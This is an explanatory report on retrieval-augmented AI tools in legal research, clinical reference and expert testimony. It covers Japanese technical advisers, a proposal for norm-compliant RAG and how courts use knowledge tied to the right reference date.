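# Retrieval-augmented language models in legal and medical work: accuracy, liability and support for expert testimony

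## How the tools work and what expert witnesses do

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system searches a collection of documents, and a language model then writes an answer from the passages found. Lawyers use RAG products to research case law, doctors use them to look up treatment guidance, and law firms use similar products to condense medical records. Some of the output is used in litigation, where it usually reaches the judge through a person with a defined role, such as an expert witness. An expert witness is a specialist who gives opinion evidence and owes the court honesty and independence. Courts want the expert's opinion to be correct, but they also have rules about what it may be based on and who must answer for it. Using a tool can break those rules even when its answers are correct.

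### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a vast quantity of writing, and training stores what it learns in billions of numbers called parameters. Johnston's introduction for lawyers, *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, describes these numbers as encoding patterns, facts and relationships from the training text. What the model learned in training is called its parametric knowledge, as distinct from the information it takes from retrieved passages.

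Parametric knowledge is broad, but it has gaps that matter to professionals. It stops at the date of training and can be thin in specialised fields (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025, *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*). A model that relies on it also cannot reliably cite the document a fact came from. The model keeps predicting text even when it lacks the relevant knowledge, which can produce a hallucination, a false or invented statement presented as fact. The kind lawyers know best is the invented citation. About six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the American attorney Steven Schwartz filed a brief full of cases that the chatbot had made up, and he later faced sanctions.

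Researchers at Facebook AI described RAG in 2020, using Wikipedia as the collection to search. That collection is the system's corpus. In legal work it might hold judgments and statutes, in medicine guidelines and journal articles. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, separate the preparation of the corpus, which happens in advance, from the work the system does for each question. The whole procedure comes to five steps, of which the first two are preparation:

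1. Software splits every document into short passages, or chunks. A long clinical guideline might become several hundred of them.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores these in an index.
3. When a user asks something, the system turns the question into a vector as well and looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Some systems use a plain keyword search instead, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, note in their account of legal tools.
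4. The system places the best few chunks in the model's input, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer from both, with citations to the passages.

The quality of the answer depends heavily on the search. If the search misses the one relevant paragraph, the model has no source to cite for that point. Retrieval also lets the operator add a new judgment or withdraw an old guideline without the slow and expensive process of retraining the model.

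A model with retrieval still draws on what it learned in training. Ishihara and colleagues describe this knowledge and the retrieved text as potentially competing, so a sentence in a well-referenced answer may not come from the references at all. The model also still makes errors, but of a different kind. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), legal AI without retrieval fabricated entire citations, whereas legal AI with retrieval tends to cite real documents in ways that are anachronistic or incomplete. These mistakes are harder to catch because checking that the case exists doesn't reveal them.

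Many systems now build on the basic five-step design. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 studies from the period up to May 2025. In 36, the system only searched text. Another 17 added a knowledge graph, which maps how things such as drugs and diseases are related. Only six were "agentic", meaning roughly that the model plans its own searches and can search again based on what it finds. Some commercial products have since adopted this agentic design.

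### Products in use in late 2026

Deep Research, part of CoCounsel Legal, is an agentic legal research assistant. According to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?*, it drafts a plan for the user's question and then runs repeated searches in Westlaw, the company's database of cases and statutes, which more than 1,200 attorney-editors maintain. It takes account of warning flags on cases that later courts have overruled or criticised. The user gets a report with citations and a log of the questions explored and the sources consulted. *CoCounsel Legal, Reimagined. Fewer Steps. Bigger Outcomes* (Ashraf and Colbert, 2026) reports that more than one million professionals in 107 countries and territories have chosen CoCounsel, but that figure covers CoCounsel as a whole, not just Deep Research.

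Clinical evidence assistants do a similar job for doctors. Wolters Kluwer (2025) announced UpToDate Expert AI that September, and the product now also takes questions in Japanese. According to Wolters Kluwer's product page, *UpToDate Expert AI*, the tool draws its answers only from UpToDate, a reference work that specialists write and grade, and links each answer to the relevant topics. A competitor, OpenEvidence, also searches curated sources. Its maker reports that over 40% of US physicians, about 400,000 people, consult it daily, a figure that the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* repeats and attributes to the company.

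Some health care workers use AI tools that their hospital has not vetted. In December 2025 Wolters Kluwer, which sells an approved alternative to such tools, commissioned a survey of 518 health care providers and administrators. Of these, 41% knew of colleagues who used unapproved AI tools and 17% had used one themselves.

Other products summarise the case files and medical records of a single claimant. MedChron, which Filevine sells to law firms, turns medical records into a dated list of events. Filevine states that every fact in the list links to the line it came from, and that the software flags handwriting for a person to check. In a press release on LegalTech Talk, Filevine also claims that MedChron identifies "deviations from the standards of care" in malpractice cases. This is a much stronger claim, because finding the date of a scan in a thousand pages of notes is clerical work,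 while whether the scan came too late is the sort of question on which courts hear expert witnesses.

### The expert's work in a medical negligence case

A patient who sues for medical negligence has to prove, among other things, that the care was substandard and that this caused harm. Lawyers and judges seldom know enough medicine to decide these questions without help. According to StatPearls, a medical reference, an expert witness in the United States establishes the standard of care and gives opinions on any deviation from it and on causation. The work in England is much the same, and the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *The Surgeon as an Expert Witness* (2019) describes it in practical detail.

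An expert witness must not have been involved in the patient's treatment. In *Providing witness statements or expert evidence as part of legal proceedings*, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, distinguishes expert witnesses from witnesses of fact, who describe events they were involved in. The court remains responsible for deciding the facts.

The expert's work begins when a solicitor sends a letter of instruction and a bundle of documents, which contains the clinical notes and perhaps scans, statements and the hospital's own investigation. The expert reads the documents and writes a chronology of the care in dispute, leaving out whatever has no bearing on the claim. A record summariser saves the most time at this stage.

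Then the expert states the standard of care, which is the level of skill that the law expects of a competent professional in the circumstances. English courts use the standard of a reasonable practitioner as judged by his or her peers, known as the Bolam test after a 1957 case. Two surgeons may treat the same condition differently and both act properly, so the expert needs to know how colleagues practise, not just what he or she would have done. The expert also needs to know how they practised at the time, which is why the College wants solicitors to pick someone who was already a consultant when the events took place. In cases about consent to treatment, however, what a doctor should have disclosed has depended since a 2015 Supreme Court decision on the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. Judges feel able to decide that for themselves, but they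 still need an expert to identify the risks and the alternatives.

Treatment outside the reasonable range is a breach of duty. The expert gives an opinion on this to the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), and lawyers have no use for a statement that the expert is certain.

To assess causation, the expert has to work out what would have happened with proper care. The College's example is a 20-year-old woman with a day's abdominal pain whose general practitioner (GP) sent her home without follow-up. Nine days later she had peritonitis from a perforated appendix. She may well be able to show that without the missed diagnosis she would have suffered for 36 hours instead of ten days. She would find it much harder to show that the delay raised her risk of a later bowel obstruction or infertility, because the scar tissue that leads to both can also come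 from the appendicitis itself or from the operation that cures it. In law, a breach that made a material contribution to the injury may still be enough, even if it was not the main cause. Breach and causation may also call for different specialists. Stewarts, a law firm, gives the example of a GP who comments only on a consultation while a neurosurgeon covers both the later operation and what earlier surgery might have achieved.

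The expert gives the opinion in a written report addressed to the court. In England and Wales, a practice direction published by the Ministry of Justice requires the report to include the expert's qualifications, the substance of the instructions, any literature or other material the expert relied on, and, where specialists disagree, the range of opinion with reasons for the expert's own view. The expert signs a statement of truth confirming that the opinions are his or her "true and complete professional opinions". Anyone who makes a false statement in such a document without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. Irish reports have similar contents, judging by the list in the Medical Independent.

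Opponents may then put written questions to the expert, and the court can direct the experts on each side to meet and record where they agree and disagree. Most disputes end before trial. The College guesses that perhaps fewer than 5% of claims that start with a letter get that far. At trial, the opposing barrister cross-examines the expert on their reasoning and depth of experience to persuade the judge that the opinion is unreliable. An expert who has copied a conclusion, whether from a textbook or from software, has to defend it in person.

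### Party experts, court experts and technical advisers

In the United States, the parties generally appoint and pay their own experts, while in Germany the court usually makes the appointment, according to Watanabe in Bruns and Suzuki's *Reactive Instruments of Social Governance* (2019). Japan follows the German pattern, and the expert there is in a sense an arm of the court. But a Japanese court generally cannot order expert testimony unless a party requests it and pays in advance. Questioning is gentler than in England or America. The presiding judge questions the expert first, the parties follow, and the rules forbid questions that insult or confuse the expert.

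England's approach falls between these. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the civil procedure rules on experts, allows a party to call its own expert only with the court's permission, and the court may direct the two sides to share a single joint expert. An expert's duty to the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying.

A technical adviser, by contrast, explains technical matters to the judge and the parties, mostly at the early stage when the court is working out what is in dispute. The explanation is not evidence. Japan introduced the role through a 2003 reform, and some translations call it "expert commissioner". In medical cases the adviser is generally a doctor. Article 92-2 of the Code of Civil Procedure, in the version on Japanese Law Translation, requires the court to hear the parties before it brings an adviser into that stage, and under Article 92-4 the court must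 end the adviser's participation if both parties ask. Watanabe admits that explanation and opinion are difficult to tell apart in practice. She also reports that courts use advisers rather little, citing 6.6% of medical cases in 2011. England's nearest equivalent is the assessor, who may write a report for the judge and whom nobody may cross-examine.

Ishihara and colleagues hope to support the technical adviser's work with a RAG system. Their paper sets out what such a system would have to do and leaves building and testing it for later. The choice of role matters because technical advisers are not cross-examined, so their mistakes have to be found some other way.

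### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether a court will consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much that evidence counts once the court has let it in.

Part 35 governs the admissibility of expert evidence in English civil cases. Sharp (2019), in *Instructing experts*, calls it restrictive because the court allows only what the proceedings reasonably require. CLEBC's *Expert Evidence* (2025), a manual for Canadian lawyers, warns that the closer an opinion comes to the ultimate issue, which the judge or jury must decide, the more likely the court is to exclude the report. This is difficult in negligence cases because an opinion on the standard of care is close to the question the judge must answer, and the manual acknowledges that the line between them is sometimes unclear.

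A court that admits an expert's opinion is not bound by it. Watanabe explains that Japanese judges evaluate expert evidence freely, except under a few special statutes. Since 1998, English judges have been able to reject a medical opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, although they rarely do. A court might therefore refuse to admit a report written with an AI tool, or admit it but give it little weight because the expert cannot explain where a statement came from. A technical adviser's explanation is not evidence, so courts do not ordinarily assess its admissibility or weight, but it may well shape how the judge understands everything else.

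### A delayed scan

Suppose that a man went to an emergency department in 2019 with a sudden severe headache, and that staff scanned his head fourteen hours later and found bleeding in the brain. He sues over the delay. Someone working on the case asks a RAG system how soon the hospital should have scanned him. The system answers "within six hours" and cites a clinical guideline. (The times and the guideline are invented.)

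The answer is accurate if it correctly describes what competent emergency doctors did in 2019. A specialist could confirm or deny this without opening the guideline.

Checking whether the sources support the answer requires someone to open the guideline. It might set six hours for patients who have had a blow to the head and not mention sudden headaches. The system has then cited a real source for a statement that the source does not support, an error called misgrounding. The six-hour figure might still be correct if the model learned it in training. Alternatively, the guideline might give six hours for sudden headaches and be wrong, in which case the answer is faithful to the source but repeats its error.

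Even when a system's answer is correct and its source supports it, the source may be unsuitable for use in court. Suppose the system correctly answers "six hours" and cites a guideline that clearly supports this. If the guideline was published in 2023, it is poor evidence of what a doctor should have known in 2019. Even if the date is not a problem, a judge in Japan who relied on the answer could infringe the parties' procedural rights if neither side had put the guideline in evidence or had a chance to contest it. Ishihara and colleagues therefore argue that a system for use in litigation must be legally compliant as well as accurate, drawing only on sources that the medical community has critically examined and that both sides can consult.

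## When an accurate answer is still legally improper

Ishihara and colleagues wrote their proposal for the early part of a Japanese medical case, when a judge with no medical training has to work out what the two sides disagree about. They published it in November 2025 and presented it that December at a workshop in Xi'an on evaluating RAG systems. The paper describes a design and reports no experiments. HIAS's *Paper of Yuya Ishihara* (2026), a notice from the institute to which three of the five authors belong, announces the workshop paper and nothing newer. The group does not appear to have published a working system or test results since.

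In January 2026, Japan's Supreme Court held its first meeting on possible uses of generative AI in civil litigation, as Kwaak (2026) reported in *Japan's Supreme Court mulls AI use in civil cases*.

The proposal is not quite consistent about the system's role. The abstract raises the possibility of replacing the technical adviser with it, while the conclusion mentions only supporting expert testimony. The difference matters because a party that doubts an adviser's impartiality can challenge the adviser under Article 92-6 of the Code of Civil Procedure, and that procedure was designed for people, not software.

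### Where technical advisers enter a case

Ishihara and colleagues divide a Japanese civil case into five stages, in which the judge arranges the issues, finds the facts, applies the law to them, writes the reasons and writes the judgment. To arrange the issues, the judge goes through each side's claims and separates the points they agree on from the points in dispute. This stage takes up much of the case. Miki's (三木, 2019) Japanese article on the technical adviser system, *民事訴訟における専門委員制度の現状と課題*, cites a Supreme Court survey in which ordinary civil cases averaged 5.1 hearings, 2.9 of them spent arranging the issues.

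Before the 2003 reform, judges had little specialist help at this stage, because a court-appointed expert gives evidence only once the issues are settled. Since then, technical advisers have provided that help. Miki describes how the Yokohama District Court uses them in medical cases. When the parties' arguments have made the disputed points reasonably specific, the court hears the parties and picks an adviser from a list. It then sends the adviser a table of the issues, copies of the necessary evidence and questions it has drafted with the parties' input. If the case later needs a court-appointed expert, the adviser can comment on the draft questions for that expert and suggest suitable names.

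Advisers can also help during fact finding, for instance by explaining a witness's technical evidence. They may question the witness directly only if the parties consent.

All this involves a lot of reading. Ishihara and colleagues consulted Murata, a former judge, who told them that courts prepare internal reference materials summarising the case and the questions for the expert. The researchers expect a RAG system to save the most work in preparing these materials.

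### Why a judge may not use private knowledge

Japanese civil procedure follows the adversarial principle, under which a neutral judge decides only on the claims and evidence that the parties submit. A judge who relied on an article he or she had read at home would infringe the parties' procedural rights, even if the article was correct. The losing side would have had no chance to point out that the article concerned a different group of patients, or that a later study had contradicted it. The judge also could not be confident that no such objection existed, because neither side had been able to raise one.

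The ban has limits. Judges have to keep up with precedents, statutes and social norms, and Japanese scholars disagree about how much a judge may look up independently. Citing a 2021 article by Okanari, Ishihara and colleagues describe it as the recognised position that a judge may use specialist knowledge without evidence only if the relevant expert community has critically verified it and the parties are guaranteed a chance to contest its use.

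The same worry shaped the law on technical advisers. According to Miki, an interim draft of the 2003 reform allowed courts to hear an adviser's "opinion". Critics objected that this would let in expert testimony without the procedural safeguards, so the final text says "explanation". Most participants in the debate held that judges had to base their final view of the facts on evidence the parties had been able to rebut. An adviser should therefore explain the general concepts and theories of a field but not comment on how the case should be decided.

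The parties must also be able to follow what the adviser tells the judge. The adviser gives explanations either at a hearing both sides can attend or in a document the court clerk copies to both. The court must then let them comment, as Watanabe notes in Bruns and Suzuki.

A judge or adviser who consults a RAG system could unintentionally bypass these safeguards. Any question may retrieve passages that neither side has filed. An adviser who asks only for background on brain haemorrhage may also receive an opinion on whether fourteen hours was too long.

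### The three requirements

Ishihara and colleagues turn these rules into three requirements for a "norm-compliant" RAG system and define what would violate each one, so that systems could eventually be tested against them.

| Requirement | How the system would meet it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sources | Limit the documents it searches and filter the results | Output that draws on a source outside the defined scope |
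| Faithfulness to the sources | Instruct the model to use the retrieved passages, and check its sentences against them | Output that comes from training, or that contradicts the source |
| The right reference date | Record when each source appeared and when it ceased to be valid | Output that rests on a source from the wrong period for the issue |

This is a much stricter test than accuracy. A true statement fails if the model produces it from its training, however useful the judge would have found it. It also fails if it comes from a guideline published after the relevant date, which depends on the issue in dispute. The authors believe that nobody had previously studied whether RAG systems comply with legal norms in this sense. They read the best-known test of legal research tools, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, as a study of accuracy and factuality.

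### Controlling the corpus

The requirement about sources comes most directly from the ban on private knowledge. The expert community must have critically validated each document, and both parties must have equal access to it. The operator can enforce these conditions by keeping documents that fail them out of the corpus or by filtering the results at the time of the search. Checking an output is simple in principle, because anyone who has the list of permitted documents can mark the output as inappropriate if its source is not on the list.

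Drawing up the list would be harder. The paper's examples of authoritative material are textbooks, peer-reviewed papers and the guidelines of professional bodies, but it does not propose anyone to rule on doubtful cases, such as a peer-reviewed paper whose result nobody has replicated. Equal access also raises problems. A hospital may subscribe to a reference work that the patient's lawyer would have to pay a lot to consult, and it is unclear whether a document that both sides could buy is equally available to both.

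The software also needs reliable records of each document's origin and status, which common designs do not keep by default. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* rates both systems that split documents along their structure and systems built on knowledge graphs as weak on provenance.

Even with a perfect list and access to all 50,000 documents in a corpus, a party might be unable to contest a passage because it does not know that the judge has seen it. The court would have to give both sides the question, the answer and the retrieved passages, much as the clerk now sends them copies of an adviser's written explanation. It could also let the parties comment on the questions before they go to the system, as the Yokohama court does with questions for advisers.

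Consent might loosen the requirement. Miki argues that parties can waive their own procedural protection, so an adviser may give an opinion on a specific point if both sides expressly agree. His conditions are that the adviser investigate as thoroughly as a court-appointed expert would, that the report go into the case record, and that the parties be able to question the adviser and contest the opinion afterwards. By the same reasoning, the parties could perhaps agree on a corpus wider than the default, provided they could still see and challenge what came out of it.

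### A correct answer from a closed library

The case of the delayed head scan in 2019 shows how a true answer can fail on this ground alone. Suppose that the technical adviser asks a RAG system how quickly competent emergency departments scanned patients with a sudden severe headache at the time. The system answers "within six hours" and cites a review that three specialists wrote in 2018. (The review is invented.)

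Suppose also that the answer is accurate, and that the 2018 review plainly supports it and is early enough to show what doctors knew in 2019. But the review is in a members-only library run by an association of lawyers who act for patients, so the patient's lawyer can open it but the hospital's lawyer cannot.

The hospital might have wanted to argue that the review covered only large hospitals with a radiologist on duty all night. That argument would fail if the answer is true of all competent departments. But the judge cannot know whether the argument would fail before hearing it, and the hospital cannot make it without reading the review, so the answer is inappropriate under the proposal.

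The defect is easy to fix. The patient's lawyer could file the review as evidence, which would give the hospital a copy and a chance to reply, or the system could find a published guideline with the same figure. Either step would make "within six hours" a proper answer.

Procedure also offers some protection when a system accurately repeats an error in a published guideline, because both sides can read the guideline and call evidence against it.

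### What other countries allow

Ishihara and colleagues write that the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany also let judges use specialist knowledge they have acquired privately, under certain conditions. The conditions they mention are that experts in the field commonly share the knowledge, or that the court discloses it to both parties and invites comment. They cite a 2023 article in Japanese by Sugiyama and do not break the claim down by country.

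Watanabe's comparison in Bruns and Suzuki concerns who appoints experts, so it neither confirms nor contradicts this. It does show that many countries allow a court to order expert testimony on its own initiative, which Japan generally does not. The American federal rules also let judges appoint experts of their own choosing. Judges with these powers have less need to rely on private reading when they lack specialist knowledge.

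In the United States, the nearest rule is Federal Rule of Evidence 201, which lets a court take judicial notice of a fact without proof only if the fact is not subject to reasonable dispute. A party who makes a timely request is entitled to be heard, which fits the paper's account well. However, the "reasonable dispute" test looks stricter than common acceptance among experts, and the standard of care in a contested negligence case would seldom meet it. The paper's claim is therefore plausible about disclosure and comment, but it is not a safe basis for concluding that an American judge may freely consult a vetted medical corpus.

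### What an approved list does to accuracy

A court that restricts a system's sources for fairness might worry that its answers will get worse. The most relevant evidence comes from neurology. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from Perplexity, a company that sells AI-assisted web search. The test used 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), half of them factual and half about a described patient. Each model answered every question four times searching the whole web and four times searching only two sites, the academy's own and that of its journals. Two neurologists scored the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

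| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, two approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

All three models improved. The weakest improved the most, and its share of wrong answers fell by about a third from 11.7% on the open web. The two stronger models gave wrong answers about as often as before, so they improved mainly on answers that had been partly right. When Sonar cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or a news site, the odds of a higher rating halved. The most capable model's ratings did not depend significantly on the type of source.

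The main weakness is that both the questions and the approved sites came from the academy's guidelines, so restricting the search pointed the models towards the answers. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the questions were partly paraphrased, that no model came close to a perfect score, and that OpenEvidence, which searches a much broader medical index, did about as well as the restricted models. However, OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, barely above what the two stronger models scored on the open web, so its result is weak support for the idea that curation itself produced the gain. A better test, which Masanneck and colleagues suggest, would ask the same questions with the search restricted to European guidelines.

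All the tests ran in March 2025 on models that are now old. The benefit was smaller for the stronger models, so it may be smaller still for current ones. The scoring was also more lenient than a court would be. An answer could count as correct despite minor errors in its reasoning, but in litigation the other side attacks the reasoning.

The study shows that a short list of good sources need not make answers worse when the list covers the question, but it cannot show what happens when the best document is missing. A court would create that situation by excluding material that only one party can see. Masanneck and colleagues also suggest that a separate program could choose the approved sources for each question. In court, the parties would need to see that choice too, because it would determine what the judge could read.

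### Experts whom the parties hire

The ban on private knowledge applies to judges, and extending it to technical advisers makes sense because their explanations reach the judge without being evidence. A party's own expert is in a different position. In Japan a party can file its expert's report as documentary evidence, as Watanabe notes in Bruns and Suzuki, and the other side can then answer it. Parties also choose experts partly for knowledge that no approved list contains, such as what a surgeon has learned from thirty years of operating. Restricting experts to a vetted corpus would exclude much of the knowledge that makes their testimony useful.

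The best reply is that an opponent can contest only what the report reveals. If an expert takes a figure from a closed database and reports only the figure, the opponent is not much better off than a party whose judge has done private research. This is a good reason to make experts disclose their sources, but not to restrict them to approved ones. American rules, for instance, let experts rely on some material that would not itself be admissible. So the source requirement does not apply to party experts in the form Ishihara and colleagues give it.

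Court-appointed experts fall between the two. They work for the court, but their opinions are evidence and the parties can question them. They also have wider authority to investigate than technical advisers. An adviser with a RAG system and a large corpus would in practice gain some of the investigative power that advisers lack under the rules, which is a further reason to tightly control the adviser's sources.

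### Knowledge from training

Probably no one can keep a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, out of its answers. The model needs that knowledge to read the retrieved passages at all. For example, it has to know that a "subarachnoid haemorrhage" is a kind of bleeding around the brain. When a fact appears in both the training data and a retrieved guideline, it may be impossible to tell which one produced the sentence. Ishihara and colleagues hope to trace each statement to its source through data attribution, a family of methods for linking a model's output to the data behind it. They concede that existing work has focused on training data, and that tracing is harder when training and retrieval compete.

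It would be more practical to ask whether a permitted passage supports each statement than to ask where the statement came from. Software can estimate this with a faithfulness score, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, and a lawyer can check it by reading the passage. Courts already treat human advisers in a similar way. A neurologist has done decades of reading that nobody has listed, and the law deals with this by disclosing the neurologist's explanation to the parties and letting them respond.

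This gives up part of the original requirement, under which anything from training is inappropriate. It also leaves a gap, because the model's training can influence which retrieved passages it uses. An answer might omit the one passage that helps the patient even though every sentence in it is well supported. Checking the sentences will not reveal the omission, so both sides need to see everything the search returned, including the passages the model did not cite.

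### Minority medical opinion

A corpus of textbooks and guidelines will mostly contain majority medical opinion, which could be unfair to either side in a negligence case. A doctor who followed a respectable minority practice may have acted properly, and a patient's case may rest on the work of a few researchers who recognised a danger before the guidelines did.

But a paper can be critically validated without majority agreement. A peer-reviewed paper that disagrees with the guideline has been through scrutiny and could be in the corpus. Ishihara and colleagues themselves expect contradictory bodies of expert knowledge to coexist for a time when medicine changes. More importantly, the list would restrict only what the judge or adviser brings into the case. A party could still file a dissenting study or call an expert who holds the minority view. The other side could then read the material,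 so the objection about private knowledge would no longer apply.

This works less well for a party that cannot afford an expert or does not know that the dissenting study exists. If the system helps to arrange the issues, the majority view may also influence which questions the court thinks are worth asking before anyone files the study. Patients have some reason to be wary, because doctors would vet the corpus. Miki reports that people already have the same concern about technical advisers in medical cases, and that this is partly why courts rely more on court-appointed experts in those cases.

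A court could reduce the risk by adding each side's filed literature to the corpus as the case goes on, and by requiring the system to report disagreement among its sources. The second measure works only if the search retrieves sources that disagree. If the system passes only the five closest passages to the model, all five may state the majority view and leave out a dissenting paper that is in the corpus.

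## Choosing knowledge from the right date

A source that experts have vetted and both sides can read may still be too new for a court. A doctor treating a patient wants the latest guideline, but a judge deciding whether a doctor was negligent eight years ago usually needs an earlier one.

In Japanese medical litigation, the reference date, the date at which knowledge must have been valid to count, depends on the issue. Ishihara and colleagues explain that courts judge negligence by the knowledge and standard of care at the time of treatment, but causation by the most up-to-date knowledge available at the close of oral argument. Doctors cannot follow advice that does not exist yet, so later discoveries should not count against them. But whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient depends on the patient's body, not on what anyone knew at the time, so the court can use the best science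 available.

### The retinopathy cases

Japanese courts applied the rule on negligence in dozens of cases about premature babies who lost their sight. In retinopathy of prematurity, abnormal blood vessels grow in a baby's unfinished retina and can detach it. Extra oxygen helps many of these babies survive but raises the risk. Photocoagulation, first reported in 1968, was one of the first treatments that worked. It destroys the outer part of the retina to stop the disease. *Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2026), a history of the disease and the lawsuits, counts 66 cases that reached a first-instance judgment, involving 146 infants.

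The outcome depended heavily on when the child was born. The family of a child born in April 1967 lost. The Supreme Court of Japan accepted that doctors then thought they could prevent the disease by keeping oxygen to the necessary minimum and no higher than 40%. Only a few hospitals had organised eye care for premature babies, and no reliable treatment existed. The families of two children born around April 1969 also lost. According to the Court, researchers had only just begun to repeat the early trials of photocoagulation at that time.

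In a case about a child born in December 1969, the Supreme Court held that a doctor's duty is measured by the level of medicine in clinical practice at the time of treatment. In early 1970 even well-equipped general and university hospitals could not routinely offer photocoagulation, so the hospital had no duty to explain it or to transfer the child. The Court also overturned a ruling against a hospital over a birth in February 1971. Mizuno (水野, 1991), in *民事判例研究*, dates that decision to March 1988 and summarises it as finding no duty to request an eye examination with photocoagulation in mind.

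However, the Supreme Court dismissed the hospital's appeal in the case of a child born in February 1976. The eye doctor had qualified less than a year earlier and had examined only two or three babies for the disease. Yoshida (吉田, 1988), in *最高裁判所判例研究*, discusses what appears to be the same case. The doctor should have examined the child frequently, sought an experienced specialist's opinion at once and referred the child in time.

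In the cases with enough detail, courts found for the doctors or hospitals in claims about 93.7% of the infants born up to 1974 but only 38.5% of those born later. The later group is small, but the history's explanation for the change, the spread of eye screening and photocoagulation in the mid-1970s, is plausible.

The December 1969 case also involved later knowledge. The family argued that the eye doctor had given steroids too late. At the time of the birth, most clinicians used steroids in the early stages of the disease. By June 1978, when argument closed in the lower court, specialists had almost entirely abandoned them because of the side effects and because nobody could tell a cure from natural recovery. The Supreme Court therefore saw no need to decide whether the dose was late. It treated the point as one of negligence and did not mention causation, so the judgment supports the causation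 rule only indirectly. The reasoning is still consistent with that rule, because giving an ineffective drug late could not have caused the child's loss of sight.

### England and the United States

English law takes the same approach to negligence. *Roe v Minister of Health*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1954, concerned two men paralysed by spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The court accepted that disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. This danger was first reported in the medical literature in 1951, so the anaesthetist had not been negligent. The judges used later knowledge to explain the injury but disregarded it when assessing the doctor's conduct, as a Japanese court would. They did not lay down a general rule about which date's knowledge courts should use to decide causation.

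American juries made a similar distinction in retinopathy trials. According to *Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a New York jury in 1976 cleared the defendants over oxygen treatment given in 1954 because it had matched accepted practice at the time. Causation was a separate issue. Once doctors learned that the disease could occur without much extra oxygen, it was harder to be sure that a short period of oxygen had blinded a particular child. These are jury trials, mostly under state law, so they illustrate the American approach to causation but don't establish a national rule.

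### A date filter

A RAG system that records the dates of its sources could apply the Japanese rules automatically. It would work out the issue from the question, and the reference date from the issue. It would then keep a document only if it meets this condition:

date of publication ≤ reference date < date of withdrawal

A document that is still valid has no withdrawal date, so the second half of the condition is always true. For a statute, the first date should be the day it takes effect, which can be years after publication. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, assembled 93 years of French tax law, including provisions that do not take effect until 2031. If no version was in force on the date, the system must report that, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* requires, and not return the current version.

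Suppose that a patient with a sudden severe headache waited ten hours for a scan in 2018. A guideline from 2014 allowed twelve hours, a revision in 2021 cut this to six, and a study in 2023 measured the harm from each hour of delay. The hearing closes in 2026. (The documents and times are invented.)

| Source | Valid | Negligence (2018) | Causation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guideline | 2014 to 2021 | Keep | Discard |
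| Revised guideline | From 2021 | Discard | Keep |
| Study of delay | From 2023 | Discard | Keep |

A system that gave priority to the newest source would answer that the hospital was four hours late, although it was two hours within the limit set by the guideline at the time. The 2023 study may show whether a faster scan would have helped, but it cannot show that the doctors were careless.

The date filter narrows the search but does not settle the standard of care. For the baby born in February 1971, it would have kept the 1968 report on photocoagulation, although the hospital had no duty to act on it. It would have excluded the Japan Pediatric Society's 1977 screening recommendations for the baby born in February 1976, even though the doctor already had a duty to examine and refer. An expert still has to say how far a practice had spread by the reference date, and to which hospitals. In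 later decisions, the Supreme Court expected more of major perinatal centres than of other hospitals.

### Missing and overlapping dates

Publication dates are usually easy to find, but most textbook chapters and journal articles never get a formal withdrawal date. Yonemura, a doctor and professor of medical law whom Ishihara and colleagues consulted, estimates that about 20% of authoritative medical sources become outdated within five years. At a constant rate, that would be about 30% over the eight years between the treatment and the hearing in the example. If the software treats a blank withdrawal date as "still valid", all of these outdated sources pass the filter for causation.

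Adding a second model to check the answers may not help. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on internet technical standards. They showed models an answer that cited a replaced document, with the dates and abstracts of both versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors from the texts alone. When the researchers added a record that listed the old document as in force because the replacement was missing from it, Gemini caught only one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made no significant difference, but a warning that the record was incomplete returned all three to roughly their original scores, with some false alarms. These numbers may not carry over to law or medicine, but an operator whose withdrawal dates are incomplete has good reason to tell the model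 so.

Old and new guidance can also both be valid for a while. *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025), which describes software built on clinical guidelines, notes that institutions adopt updates at different times and set their own schedules for training staff. Some revisions add advice where there was none, as with an American thyroid cancer guideline discussed in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). The last 2024 version the paper cites had no explicit instruction on initial treatment for certain patients with invasive or fast-growing disease, while the first 2025 version suggested radiotherapy or drug treatment from the start. If a filter switched versions on a single date, a doctor who followed the old version a day later would look negligent.

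A transition period would help, but the parties may disagree about its length. Even the retinopathy judgments conflict, and no single withdrawal date for steroid treatment would fit both. In the December 1969 case, steroids were close to common practice at the time of the birth. In the case of the two children born around April 1969, drug treatment had apparently already fallen out of use. The Supreme Court accepted both findings because each was supported by the evidence in its own case.

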